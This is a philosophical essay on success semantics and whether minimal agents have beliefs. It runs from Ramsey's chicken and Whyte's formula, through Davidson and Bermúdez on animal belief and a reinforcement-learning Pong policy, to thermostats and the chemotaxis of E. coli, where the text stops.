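# Success semantics and belief in minimal agents, from animals to game-playing policies

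## What success semantics says, and how a trained policy works

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about the content of beliefs, meaning the conditions under which they are true. According to the theory, a belief's content is whatever condition would make the actions it produces succeed. Someone who believes that the spare key is under the mat will lift the mat when she wants to get in, and lifting it will get her in if the key is there. So the content of her belief is that the key is under the mat.

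Most of the philosophers who worked on success semantics had human beings in mind. But the basic idea doesn't involve language, and the theory starts from action, which many things without language are capable of. Minimal agents, such as a hen, a bacterium or a program that plays video games, act on their surroundings towards some outcome but have no language. Using success semantics to work out which minimal agents have beliefs is harder than it looks, because the philosophers who built the theory did so for a different purpose.

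### Ramsey's chicken

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in a single paragraph of his half of a 1927 symposium, Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions*. In his example, a chicken avoids a certain sort of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with it. Ramsey allowed that we can say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous and mean merely that it avoids them for this reason. For this kind of belief, he thought the pragmatists might well be right that the behaviour is tied to poison in particular because it is useful if and only if the caterpillars really are poisonous. He then generalised that any actions for whose usefulness p is a necessary and sufficient condition "might be called a belief that p", and that the belief is true if the actions are useful.

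To find the condition, suppose that eating a safe caterpillar is worth +1 to the chicken, eating a poisonous one is worth −5, and leaving a caterpillar alone is worth 0.

| | The caterpillar is poisonous | The caterpillar is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Eat it | −5 | +1 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the caterpillar beats eating it by 5 in the left-hand column and loses by 1 in the right-hand one. Leaving it is therefore the better action if and only if the caterpillar is poisonous, so by Ramsey's recipe the content of the chicken's belief is that the caterpillar is poisonous. The chicken may well go by stripes, but if it passes up a harmless species with the same stripes, it has lost a meal and had a false belief. An account that took content from whatever triggers the behaviour would give "striped" instead, and would make it hard to say what mistake the chicken makes when it avoids a harmless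 mimic. Ramsey's recipe takes content from what the creature does with a representation. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, agree with the philosopher Ruth Millikan that most theories neglect this and look almost entirely at how representations come about.

The table also shows that the content of the chicken's belief depends on what counts as success. If success means fulfilling a desire not to be poisoned, leaving the caterpillar succeeds in both columns, so the chicken's belief is true whatever the world is like. If success means fulfilling a desire for food, leaving the caterpillar never succeeds. To get the content "poisonous", we need either a comparison between the available actions or a desire that covers both cases (to eat the caterpillar if it is safe, and otherwise not).

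After introducing the chicken, Ramsey set it aside. He wrote that he did not wish to play down this kind of belief, but that his subject was beliefs expressed in words, or possibly in images or other symbols, which a thinker consciously asserts or denies. He considered those beliefs the most proper subject for logical criticism. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, takes this to mean that the recipe should not extend to verbal beliefs, which is a stronger claim than Ramsey made. A few pages later, Ramsey asked why he should want to feel belief towards a sentence when it holds, and disbelief when it does not, except that the effects are "more often satisfactory" that way. He therefore connected verbal beliefs to usefulness too, though only as a tendency.

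In this passage, Ramsey takes the mental side of the chicken's belief to consist of parts of its behaviour. He does not require an inner state that causes the behaviour, so his wording makes it hard to deny that a thermostat has beliefs.

### Whyte's general formula

J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's sketch into a general theory in 1990. On his formula, which Nanay quotes, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action it would cause in combination with any given desire fulfils that desire. In Whyte's theory, a belief produces action only together with a desire, whereas Ramsey's sketch had only the action.

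The words "any desire" matter because a single desire is not enough to fix what a belief means. Suppose a farmer believes that some mushrooms are poisonous. If she wants a safe dinner, she leaves them in the field, and if she wants to be rid of rats, she uses them as bait. The actions and their results differ, but both actions depend on the mushrooms being poisonous. Dokic and Engel make the general point that results change with the desire, while the truth condition is whatever stays the same across all desires. We can't make that comparison for a creature with only one desire and one response. If a state inside it stops it from pecking at something, we could equally well call that state a belief that the thing is poisonous or an urge to leave it alone.

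Beliefs also come in degrees, which the formula leaves out. Let q be how strongly the chicken expects poison, from 0 to 1. Eating is then worth (1 − q) × 1 − 5q on average, or 1 − 6q, so a chicken that maximises its payoff leaves the caterpillar whenever q is above one in six. At q = 0.2 it goes hungry even though it expects four such caterpillars in five to be fine. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives a starker case, in which Ida believes p to degree 0.5 and is offered a bet that pays $500 if p is false and costs her nothing otherwise. She takes it, and her action succeeds if p is false, whereas an action based on a belief that p should succeed if p is true. Dokic and Engel reply that we should first work out what the state would make the agent do if it were a full belief, take the content from that, and only then ask how strongly she holds it. The reply works for the chicken,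 since a chicken certain of poison would leave the caterpillar, and would be right to do so only if there was poison. But if a creature is never certain of anything, the reply makes the content of all its beliefs depend on what it would do in a state it is never in.

### What a belief is about, and whether there is one

We can ask what a given belief is about (the content question) or whether a creature has any beliefs at all (the existence question). Success semantics was developed to answer the content question, and its defenders have mostly taken the beliefs for granted. Dokic and Engel do so explicitly. They start with an organism whose beliefs and desires already play their normal causal roles, and say the principle can then be used to derive what makes the beliefs true and what satisfies the desires. They treat how the organism came to have such states as a preliminary matter, to which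 evolutionary history may be relevant.

Other formulations answer the content question and the existence question together. In Shojaeenejad's master's thesis *Success Semantics* (2017), what makes an agent's state a belief that p is its tendency to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if p were true. On this account, anything with such states has beliefs. Anyone who wants to use the theory as a test for minimal agents needs this reading, and José Luis Bermúdez has applied a version of it to animals.

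The content question can be too easy to answer. A pine cone closes its scales in damp air. Closing is useful to the tree if and only if the weather is wet, since wet seeds do not travel far, so Ramsey's recipe assigns the content "it is wet", even though the scales are dead tissue. Finding a condition under which a behaviour is useful shows what content we could assign if there were a belief, but leaves open whether there is one. Whyte's version also requires a state that would combine with different desires to produce different actions, and a pine cone has no such state. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether that extra requirement is enough and how to check that a hen or a neural network meets it.

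### False company and locked cupboards

Whyte's word "guarantees" has drawn most of the criticism. A man correctly believes that the biscuits are in the cupboard, but he wrongly believes that the cupboard is upstairs, and he comes back with nothing. His true belief about the biscuits did not guarantee success, because he acted on it together with a false one. Simon Blackburn, in a passage that Nanay quotes, says that an indefinite amount of "rubbish in her head" can misdirect an agent who has got the relevant fact right.

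The standard reply treats beliefs like unknowns in simultaneous equations. If the belief about the biscuits, B1, is true, one action will succeed if B2 and B3 are also true, another will succeed if B4 and B5 are also true, and so on. The content of B1 is what it contributes to success in all these cases. This seems reasonable as long as the belief is involved in many different actions.

Obstacles cause more trouble for the theory, because the man can have only true beliefs and still fail if the cupboard is locked. Robert Brandom used this kind of case to object that ignorance threatens success as much as error does. Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, so the locked door makes one of the man's beliefs false after all. Nanay replies with a dilemma. If this no-impediment belief is whatever the man needs to believe in order to try, it may be only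 that he has a chance, and that belief can be true even when he fails. If it is defined as whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the rest, the theory is true by definition and empty.

Dokic and Engel defend the guarantee differently. They argue that when I succeed in lifting a glass, my success puts me in a position to know that no glue was holding it down. This knowledge is implicit, and I need not have thought about glue beforehand. González de Prado Salas (2018) objects in *Still Unsuccessful* that this supplies knowledge only when the action succeeds, and those cases were never a problem. The theory needs a false belief when the action fails, but a failed lift puts nobody in a position to conclude that nothing was in the way. This objection looks decisive to me because the implicit knowledge is missing in the cases where the theory needs it.

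His next worry bears directly on minimal agents. Even if an agent somehow represents the absence of every obstacle, we still have to separate what a particular belief is about from those no-obstacle conditions, and we can only do that by comparing actions. Take the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Rotten pasta spoils the cooking, but the water can still be used to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C. Salt spoils the calibration but not the cooking. Comparing the two actions therefore removes the absence of rotten pasta and the absence of salt from what the belief is about. Very low air pressure would spoil both actions, so its absence stays in until we find a third action that it does not affect. An animal that uses a representation for only a few things has far too few actions to remove every obstacle this way. Its belief would then be that there is a fly over there, no gust of wind,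 no falling leaf, and so on without end.

### Nanay's retreat to probability

Nanay gives up the guarantee, and most of the theory's range with it. His version covers only what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede and guide an action. To eat an apple I have to represent roughly where it is, how big it is and how heavy, or my hand will go to the wrong place with the wrong grip. Getting these things right does not guarantee the apple (it might explode), but it makes success more likely. So a pragmatic representation has C as its correctness condition if and only if C raises the probability of success of the action that the representation immediately precedes:

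P(success | C) > P(success | not C)

He adds two conditions. First, the increase must hold whatever else is going on in the agent's mind, which deals with the problem of rubbish in the head. Second, the action must not be a proper part of a larger action whose success the representation also makes more likely. Otherwise, a representation that guides my grasping of the apple would equally count as a representation for reaching towards it.

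Nanay argues that pragmatic representations are not beliefs, using a demonstration from science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, then try to throw a ball into a basket. They miss to the left at first, but start to hit after several attempts. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. While they relearn it, they see the basket where it is and their beliefs about its location stay the same, but whatever guides the arm changes. Nanay concludes that it is not a belief, because a belief would have been sensitive to those other beliefs. He thinks that any animal capable of goal-directed action, such as fleeing or chasing prey, must have pragmatic representations. One answer to the existence question is therefore that the chicken may represent the world, correctly or incorrectly, without having any beliefs.

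The probability formula also has trouble picking out the right content. González de Prado Salas imagines a frog in the Northern Hemisphere that shoots its tongue at a fly. The fly's being in the Northern Hemisphere raises the probability of a catch, since a fly in the Southern Hemisphere is out of reach. The fly's being slightly to the right of where the frog aims also raises it, because tongues drift a little, and the frog is more likely to catch a fly just off target than one that could be anywhere else in the universe. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most does not help, because "the fly is there and there is no gust of wind" raises it more than "the fly is there", so the content would again have to rule out an endless list of obstacles.

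I do not see a way to solve this problem within the formula as it stands. But it affects the content question much more than the existence question, because the rival conditions differ over exactly what the frog's state is about, and none of them is a reason to think the frog has no such state. Shojaeenejad keeps the probability idea but applies it to beliefs again, starting with the content of whole sets of beliefs.

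### Where desires get their content

The account so far explains belief in terms of desire, but desires are about things too. The obvious companion formula is that a desire is for whatever the actions it causes would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true, but the two formulas together are circular.

Whyte's solution, in 1991, was to find some desires whose content can be explained without beliefs. *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler 2006) reconstructs the proposal. Suppose I want chocolate, go to the fridge and get some. Getting it makes the desire go away and makes me more likely to go to the fridge the next time I have that desire. A basic desire is for the outcome that has both effects. The second effect is needed because an outcome can end a desire without satisfying it. A glass of sour milk can end hunger, but it doesn't make people more likely to drink sour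 milk the next time they are hungry. Whyte then used the basic desires to fix what some beliefs are about, and used those beliefs to fix the content of the remaining desires, such as a wish to be cremated, which no outcome could reinforce.

Chandler objects that the last step cannot work. The formula for beliefs refers to any desire with which a belief would combine, so we cannot apply it until we know what all those desires are for, including the ones we hoped to explain. This is a serious problem for human beings, but it may well not arise for a minimal agent. If all the agent's desires are basic, none remain to be explained after the second step, and the construction can stop there.

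Whyte's test can misidentify what a basic desire is for. Suppose someone wants real cherries but unknowingly gets good imitations. Her craving may go away, and she may return to the same shop, so by Whyte's test she wanted imitation cherries. Whyte proposed that the test should still hold however much her senses improved. The ability to tell real cherries from imitations counts as a relevant improvement, and the ability to perceive subatomic particles presumably does not, but it is hard to say why without mentioning what she wanted.

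A later amendment starts with something more basic, sensory inclinations such as hunger, thirst, itches and the liking for a taste. Their objects are states of the agent herself. The taste of cherry quiets the liking for that taste and reinforces whatever led to it, whether or not the cherry was real and whether or not she has any view about that. Because this doesn't require belief, an infant or a vole can have sensory inclinations. The first layer of representations gets its content from the external conditions under which acting on them satisfies the inclinations, and further desires and beliefs build on that layer. Defenders of the amendment allow that "perception" may be a better word than "belief" for this first layer. On this account, the chicken represents something like "eating this will end in feeling sick", and nothing about toxins.

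The amendment relies on experience, such as how itches and tastes feel to a creature, which is an awkward starting point for a machine. Reinforcement is much easier to apply to machines.

### A program that learns Pong

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, and they are often tested on old video games. Pong, on the Atari 2600, is one of the simplest. Two paddles, one on each side of the screen, move up and down to hit a ball back and forth. The program controls one paddle, and whoever misses the ball concedes a point.

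The environment is the game, including its current state. On this console the state fits into 128 bytes of memory, which include the positions of the ball and the paddles. The program receives only an observation, a picture of 210 by 160 pixels, and has to choose one of three moves (up, down or stay). The rule that turns observations into moves is the policy. It is usually a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that takes in the pixels and outputs a probability for each move. The game then advances and produces a new picture, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

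The reward is +1 when the program wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 the rest of the time. Training aims at the largest total of future rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a point won 50 steps from now counts for about 0.6 of a point won now. The weights start out random, so the paddle moves erratically and the program loses nearly every point. Occasionally it hits the ball by luck. Training changes the weights to make moves that led to reward more likely, and after enough games the program moves the paddle to where the ball is.

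This resembles half of Whyte's account of basic desires. Reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, just as getting chocolate strengthens the habit of going to the fridge. The other half has no obvious counterpart, because winning a point does not make anything in the network go away. The finished policy turns pictures into moves. Engineers usually freeze its weights and remove the reward signal after training, so if the policy has a desire to win, that desire has to be somewhere in the network.

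A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so the policy needs some memory. Engineers can feed it the last few frames together, or use a network that passes a set of numbers from each step to the next, which can carry information forward for much longer.

Training comes in two broad kinds. A model-free method learns which moves pay without learning what they lead to. One standard version, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from making move a in situation s, and corrects it after every step:

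Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum runs over the moves a′ available in it, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose that "up" currently has the value 0.2, that no reward arrives, and that the best move in the next situation has the value 0.5. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1, the value of "up" rises to about 0.23. Over many games, the value of a won point spreads back to the moves that set it up. A model-based method learns to predict the next situation from the present one and the move, and chooses by working out where different moves would lead. If the scoring changed so that missing the ball won the point, a model-based program that received the new rule could work out at once that it should avoid the ball. A model-free one would go on hitting the ball until further training had corrected its stored values. These labels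 describe how the training works, so a network trained by a model-free method might still have come to compute something like a model internally.

In the trained policy's network, some pattern of activity moves the paddle up. Moving up succeeds if and only if the ball is going to arrive above the paddle, so on Ramsey's account the pattern is about the ball's arriving above the paddle. Success semantics therefore answers the content question, at least roughly. But the policy has only had one goal, so it has the same problem as the creature with one desire and one response. The pattern could just as well be a command to move up.

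A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as a second input alongside the picture, so the goal can change while the weights stay the same. When a ball comes in high, the policy raises the paddle if its goal is to return the ball and keeps the paddle low if its goal is to let the ball through. If the same internal pattern produces both moves, and both succeed only when the ball is coming in high, the network has something much closer to the farmer's belief about the mushrooms.

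Engineers have a "belief" of their own, and it is not the philosophers' one. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the environment, given everything observed so far. Suppose that the screen is so blurred that the ball's apparent direction is right only 80% of the time, and that at the start left and right are equally likely. One blurred glimpse of movement to the right puts the probability of "right" at 0.8. A second, independent glimpse that agrees with it takes the probability to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, provided that the ball has not turned round in between. In general, after a move a and a new observation o, the update is

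b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum combines the old probabilities with the rules of the game to give a prediction for each possible state, and the factor in front of it weights that prediction by how well the state fits the new picture. An engineer who knows the rules can run this calculation outside the network and give the policy the result. A network that has only pixels and a memory isn't given that result. Training may have led it to keep something equivalent in its memory, or it may rely on a few reflexes that happen to work against this opponent, and either could produce a score of 21 to nothing.

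## The case for beliefs in animals without language

A dog chases a cat up a tree and keeps barking at the bottom after the cat slips away unseen. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is still up there. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, who discussed a version of this example, denied that dogs believe anything. He held that belief requires language, by which he meant the ability to speak and to understand what others say and think. If he was right, we could still work out the conditions under which an animal's actions succeed, but those conditions would not be the content of any belief.

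### Davidson's main argument

Davidson never set out his main argument in quite this form, but Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it from two of his papers:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes (beliefs, desires, hopes and other attitudes towards something that could be true or false) has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

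It follows that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes at all.

Roskies finds it plausible that desires and hopes require beliefs. Anyone who uses success semantics should agree, at least about desires, because on Whyte's version a desire produces action only when combined with a belief.

Davidson appealed to surprise to show that believing requires the concept of belief. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson took this to mean that the man now believes his earlier belief was false, which he couldn't do without the concept of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* describes a simpler account by Peter Carruthers, in which the man doesn't have to think about his own beliefs. He needs only a mechanism that detects a conflict between "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my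 pocket". When it detects one, he becomes more alert, his eyes widen and he attends to the pocket. His surprise is his awareness of these changes.

Young children are also a problem for Davidson's argument. Two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. But most developmental psychologists think children lack a full concept of belief until about four, when they start to pass tests that require them to recognise someone else's false belief. Other psychologists, who measured where infants look instead of asking them questions, concluded that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. Roskies points out that Davidson's argument fails either way. If children acquire the concept at four, they have beliefs before they have the concept, and if they acquire it in infancy, it doesn't require language.

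Davidson may have had a weaker concept in mind, the understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. He thought that a creature could get this understanding only by triangulation, which means comparing its own view of an object with another creature's, and that this comparison requires language. Roskies replies that two creatures could respond jointly to an object without speaking. She adds that a creature must already take the other to be part of an external world before it can compare their views, so triangulation can't be the source of the idea of an external world.

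She also cites experiments on surprise. Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Monkeys, which never learn to talk, also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations.

This evidence does not fit easily with Carruthers's account. If he is right, infants can be surprised without any concept of belief, so Wynn's results do not show that they have one. But then Davidson loses his reason for thinking that believers need the concept. If Davidson is right about surprise, infants and monkeys have the concept without language. His best reply is to deny that longer looking is surprise. He would then have only triangulation to support the link with language, and triangulation does not seem to require speech.

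### The cat, the maple and the meaty bone

Davidson had two other arguments about what an animal believes. The first is that beliefs are more fine-grained than the situations they are about. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but doesn't believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. We can find this out by asking her, but we have no such way to learn whether the dog thinks the cat is up the maple, up the tree, or up the tallest thing in the yard. The second argument is that a belief about cats requires many other beliefs, such as that cats are animals, that they last through time, and that they move about, and that we have no adequate grounds for attributing these to an animal without speech.

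John Searle and Colin McGinn objected that failing to find out what a creature thinks does not prove that it thinks nothing. They were right, but Davidson said he was not relying on that inference. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, argues that all of Davidson's arguments should be read as showing only that we could never confirm thought in animals, not that animals lack it. No two people share all their background beliefs about cats, so a strict version of the demand for further beliefs would stop them from having beliefs about the same animal.

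Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, discuss a similar dispute about a dog called Fido, who has watched his master bury a meaty bone. D. M. Armstrong argued that we can report which thing Fido's belief is about, and where he takes it to be, without claiming to capture how he thinks of it. Stephen Stich replied that this credits Fido with a concept he doesn't have. Fido knows nothing about the anatomical function of bones, would ignore the collar bone of a blue whale, and would chew a plastic bone coated in flavoured soy. Andrews and Radenovic answer that a child who picks out the chicken bones on her plate may know no more anatomy than Fido, and we still credit her with the concept of a bone. This is a good objection to Stich's standard for having a concept, which is far too high. It doesn't settle how Fido thinks of the bone, but we don't need to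 know that to make the kind of report Armstrong describes.

### Bermúdez's second-hand theory

José Luis Bermúdez's book *Thinking without Words* (2003) is the most developed attempt to apply success semantics to animals. As Butterfill explains in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez* (2004), Bermúdez takes theories that are coherent but too limited for human thought, and asks whether they might fit creatures whose thinking is limited in the same ways. He thinks success semantics is probably such a theory, wrong about humans but roughly right for animals without language.

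A person can believe that Napoleon died on Saint Helena and never do anything that depends on it. Bermúdez thinks that animals can think only about observable states of affairs in their surroundings. If he is right, most of what a hen believes should make some difference to what it does, which makes success semantics attractive for animals. The drawback is that a hen does fewer things than a person, so we have fewer actions to compare.

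Bermúdez (2003), in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Toward an Ontology*, takes the content of a belief to be its utility condition and the content of a desire to be its satisfaction condition. The two definitions are:

- The utility condition of a belief is the condition that would have to hold for the desires associated with the belief to be satisfied.
- The satisfaction condition of a desire is the state of affairs that would bring the behaviour it causes to an end, "in the right way".

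Suppose a squirrel is digging at the foot of an oak. We can find out what it wants by seeing what ends the digging in the right way, a condition that excludes endings such as exhaustion or the arrival of a fox. The squirrel carries on when it turns up a stone or an empty shell and stops when it gets a nut, so it wants a nut. Digging in that spot will produce a nut only if one is buried there, so the squirrel believes that a nut is buried there.

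Now suppose that the same squirrel, when full, chases other squirrels away from that spot. This protects its store only if a nut is buried there. If one internal state causes both the digging and the chasing, we have some reason to call it a belief about the nut rather than just an urge to dig.

Bermúdez's method, like Whyte's appeal to basic desires, avoids the circularity of defining beliefs and desires in terms of each other, but it relies on what stops the behaviour, which an observer can see.

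The method assumes that the squirrel has beliefs and desires, which Bermúdez argues for separately. According to Butterfill, Bermúdez counts a creature as a real thinker if its decisions involve structured representations and reasoning about the consequences of its actions. So even in its main application to animals, success semantics doesn't determine which animals have beliefs. That depends on whether they choose actions because of the consequences they expect, which psychologists can test by making a reward unattractive after training.

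### Poison, bitterness or a kind of caterpillar

Suppose that all the poisonous caterpillars in Ramsey's farmyard are bitter and belong to one striped species, and that the other caterpillars are harmless and taste fine. Leaving a caterpillar alone is then useful if and only if it is poisonous, but the same is true of being bitter and of belonging to the striped species. We therefore have three candidates for what the chicken believes, and we can't use its success to choose between them. Bermúdez accepts that existing versions of success semantics have a serious problem of this kind.

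He first asks how the animal divides its surroundings into separate, bounded objects that it can think about. We can test this by seeing what it can tell apart and keep track of. In one experiment that Andrews and Radenovic describe, rhesus monkeys watched a researcher put two aubergines behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen was lifted, the monkeys looked longer if there was only one aubergine. This suggests that they kept track of two separate objects they could not see. If a chicken could do the same with caterpillars, we would have reason to say that its beliefs are about caterpillars rather than patches of stripes.

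But the same caterpillar is poisonous, bitter and striped, so identifying the object does not tell us which of these the chicken has in mind. Bermúdez (2003), in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Modes of Presentation*, says that identifying the objects can only be a first step. A utility condition is a state of affairs, however anyone describes it, and a creature can apprehend the same state of affairs in many ways. We also have to work out how this creature apprehends it.

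We could narrow the list with more experiments, such as giving the chicken harmless caterpillars with a bitter coating and harmless ones with painted stripes. If it rejects the bitter ones whatever they look like and eats the painted ones, we can drop "striped species". But if we take the belief's content to be whatever the chicken responds to, we are again taking content from the trigger, and a chicken that rejects a bitter but harmless caterpillar would count as making no mistake.

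Colin Allen's conditions for crediting an animal with a concept, which Andrews and Radenovic quote, help to avoid this. The animal must systematically tell some Xs from some non-Xs, detect some of its own errors, and be able to learn from them. Suppose a hungry chicken eventually eats a few of the bitter, harmless caterpillars, doesn't get sick, and from then on uses some other sign to pick out the poisonous ones. It has treated its earlier refusals as mistakes, and they were mistakes about poison. If it goes on refusing everything bitter, "bitter" is the safer description of its concept.

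No experiment of this kind can distinguish "poisonous" from "bad for my stomach", at least if the chicken never does anything for which the difference matters. We can remove some of the remaining ambiguity by stipulating that "poisonous", in a report about chickens, means no more than their behaviour supports. The resulting belief is vague but still a belief, since people have vague beliefs too, as the child with the chicken bones shows.

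### Salted peanuts

In a 2003 review of Bermúdez's book for the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor objected to the definition of desire. Getting food may end an animal's hunger, but the animal will keep searching if it also means to hoard some. The squirrel at the oak might well bury its nut somewhere else and start digging again. Fodor thought that a desire's satisfaction condition is, at best, whatever ends the desire. Even that account has trouble with salted peanuts, because eating them satisfies a desire for them but leaves you wanting more.

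The peanut example is a problem for Bermúdez's definition, and for Whyte's, which also requires that getting what you want makes the desire go away. If we get the desire wrong, we also get the belief wrong, because we work out the utility condition from what the animal wants. But at most, we have misdescribed the squirrel's beliefs and desires. Fodor himself did not doubt that an animal's behaviour depends on what it believes and wants.

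His more general complaint was that Bermúdez confuses what animal thoughts are with how we find out about them. String theory is true if there are strings, whether or not anyone can ever test it. Similarly, a hen's having a belief can't consist in its passing our tests. This is a good objection to treating success semantics as a definition that we apply by watching behaviour, but we can still use patterns of successful action as evidence. The objection also implies that an animal which fails every test we can think of may still have beliefs.

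Fodor thought that animals probably think much as we do, using an inner "language of thought" that they do not speak. He asked how a child could learn that "it's raining" expresses the thought that it is raining if, as Bermúdez claims, nobody can think about thoughts before having a language. This is a problem for Bermúdez's sharp line between thinkers with and without language, but not for the claim that animals have beliefs.

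Bermúdez suggests that we understand human thought better than thought without language, because to grasp a thought is to understand a sentence that expresses it. Butterfill replies that nobody has explained what understanding a sentence is either, so thought without language is no more mysterious than ours. He adds that Bermúdez's theory conflicts with some of the psychology it is meant to support. Renée Baillargeon, whose experiments on infants Bermúdez cites, thinks that infants form hypotheses about physical events and revise them in the light of new evidence. Bermúdez agrees that infants think, but he believes they are capable only of something more primitive.

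### Guiding an action without a belief

Nanay challenges the case for animal belief more directly by arguing that the states that guide actions are not beliefs. When the thrower wore the distorting goggles, his aim changed but his beliefs about the basket stayed the same.

He finds the same split in visual illusions. A poker chip surrounded by smaller chips looks bigger than an identical chip surrounded by larger ones. People misjudge its size, but the illusion hardly affects how wide they open their fingers when they reach for it. Other researchers have questioned the conditions of these experiments. If the results are correct, accurate behaviour isn't enough to show that a creature has an accurate belief, and a hen that pecks precisely at grain might have no beliefs about the grain at all.

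The argument works for human beings because we have evidence of their beliefs besides their actions. The thrower can tell us where he thinks the basket is. We have no such report from the hen, so the goggles case doesn't show that its pecking fails to match its beliefs, or that the hen has no beliefs. Nanay doesn't claim otherwise, and leaves open what animals have besides action-guiding states.

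Nanay's theory also has trouble with the chicken example, although he presents the theory as a return to it. He considers a woman who slaps Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. Slapping Leach and slapping Grant take the same movement, so he concludes that the same state guides both. That state represents where the man's face is and how it is turned, but not who he is. By the same reasoning, a chicken that turns away from a caterpillar makes the same movement whether the caterpillar is poisonous or merely dull. The state that guides the movement would represent where the caterpillar is, and something else would have to represent it as poisonous.

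The squirrel's return to its nut is even harder to explain on Nanay's account. The state that sends the squirrel back to the oak has lasted while the nut was out of sight, and in the imagined case it leads to digging or chasing, depending on what the squirrel wants. A state that immediately precedes one movement can't do that. Nanay gives a good reason not to infer beliefs from skilled movement alone, but he has not explained behaviour like the squirrel's without appealing to belief.

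### Believing without content

Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, accepts that the barking dog believes something but denies that its belief has content. On his view, the dog's attitude is directed at a situation, the cat being up the tree, but does not represent that situation in a way that could be true or false. He thinks attitudes that can be true or false require language.

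Hutto's main target is teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive a state's content from what evolution or learning shaped it to respond to. He relies on another of Fodor's objections. If every poisonous caterpillar in the chicken's past was also bitter, then natural selection favoured avoiding things that were both, and that history doesn't determine whether the chicken represents them as poisonous or as bitter. Hutto concludes that natural selection can explain what a creature's state is aimed at, but not how the creature represents it. The objection seems to apply to success semantics as well, since "useful if and only if" doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions either.

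He still calls these states beliefs, because we attribute beliefs every day to creatures that don't talk. Tamar Gendler would not, because she reserves "belief" for states that a thinker revises at once when the total evidence changes, and calls the more automatic kind "aliefs". We can partly test whether the dog meets her standard by letting it see the cat leave. If it stops barking and runs after the cat, its state looks more like a belief, but if it goes on barking at the empty tree, "alief" may be the better word.

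Hutto's view allows for belief in animals, but it fits less well with success semantics, which is a theory of truth conditions and so does not apply to beliefs that lack them. A defender of success semantics can question the inference that a belief has no truth condition because no particular description captures it. Some philosophers take what we believe to be a state of affairs, or a set of possible worlds (the ways things could be if the belief were true), and neither requires a particular description. Barking at the foot of the tree can lead to a catch only if the cat is up there. If the dog's state guides what it does across several goals, and success each time depends on the cat being there, that condition is enough to make the dog wrong once the cat has gone, even if we never learn whether the dog thinks of the tree as a maple.

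## The objection that thermostats and bacteria would have beliefs

A thermostat closes a switch to turn on the heating when a room gets cold. Closing the switch is useful if and only if the room is colder than its owner wants, so by Ramsey's recipe the thermostat believes that the room is too cold. Most people would say that it has no beliefs. The liberality objection is that success semantics attributes beliefs too freely, because it attributes them to thermostats and bacteria as well as to hens and squirrels.

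We could dismiss the pine cone because nothing inside it functions as a belief, but a thermostat is harder to dismiss. In the older kind, a metal coil tightens or loosens with the temperature, and its movement works the switch. Allen (2001) notes in *Intentionality* that the plastic housing may also expand in the heat, but only the coil helps turn the furnace on and off. The coil's internal state therefore varies with the temperature and causes the action. If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat on a cold night, the coil warms up and the heating stays off. By Ramsey's recipe, the thermostat then has a false belief that the room is warm enough.

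We could reply that a warm room benefits the owner, not the thermostat, so the success isn't the thermostat's own. But this reply doesn't work for bacteria, which can starve if they go the wrong way.

### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating thin filaments. When its motors all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line for about a second, which is called a run. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, leaving it pointing in a roughly random direction. The cell can't steer towards food, but it can tumble less often when conditions are improving.

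The bacterium needs a short memory to do this. Receptors on its surface bind chemicals such as the amino acid aspartate. When aspartate increases, the receptors become less active and the motors reverse less often. Meanwhile, enzymes slowly attach methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them active again. The number of methyl groups therefore reflects roughly how much aspartate there was a few seconds ago. Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg found in 1986 that the cell in effect compares the last second with the three seconds before it.

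In a simplified version, let c be the average concentration over the last second and m the average over the previous three. The cell tumbles less often when c − m is above zero. If c is 12 and m is 10, the cell is probably heading towards more aspartate and is likely to keep going. Suppose runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second. At 20 micrometres per second, the cell gains 30 micrometres on an average run towards the food and loses 20 on an average run away, so it moves closer overall without choosing a direction.

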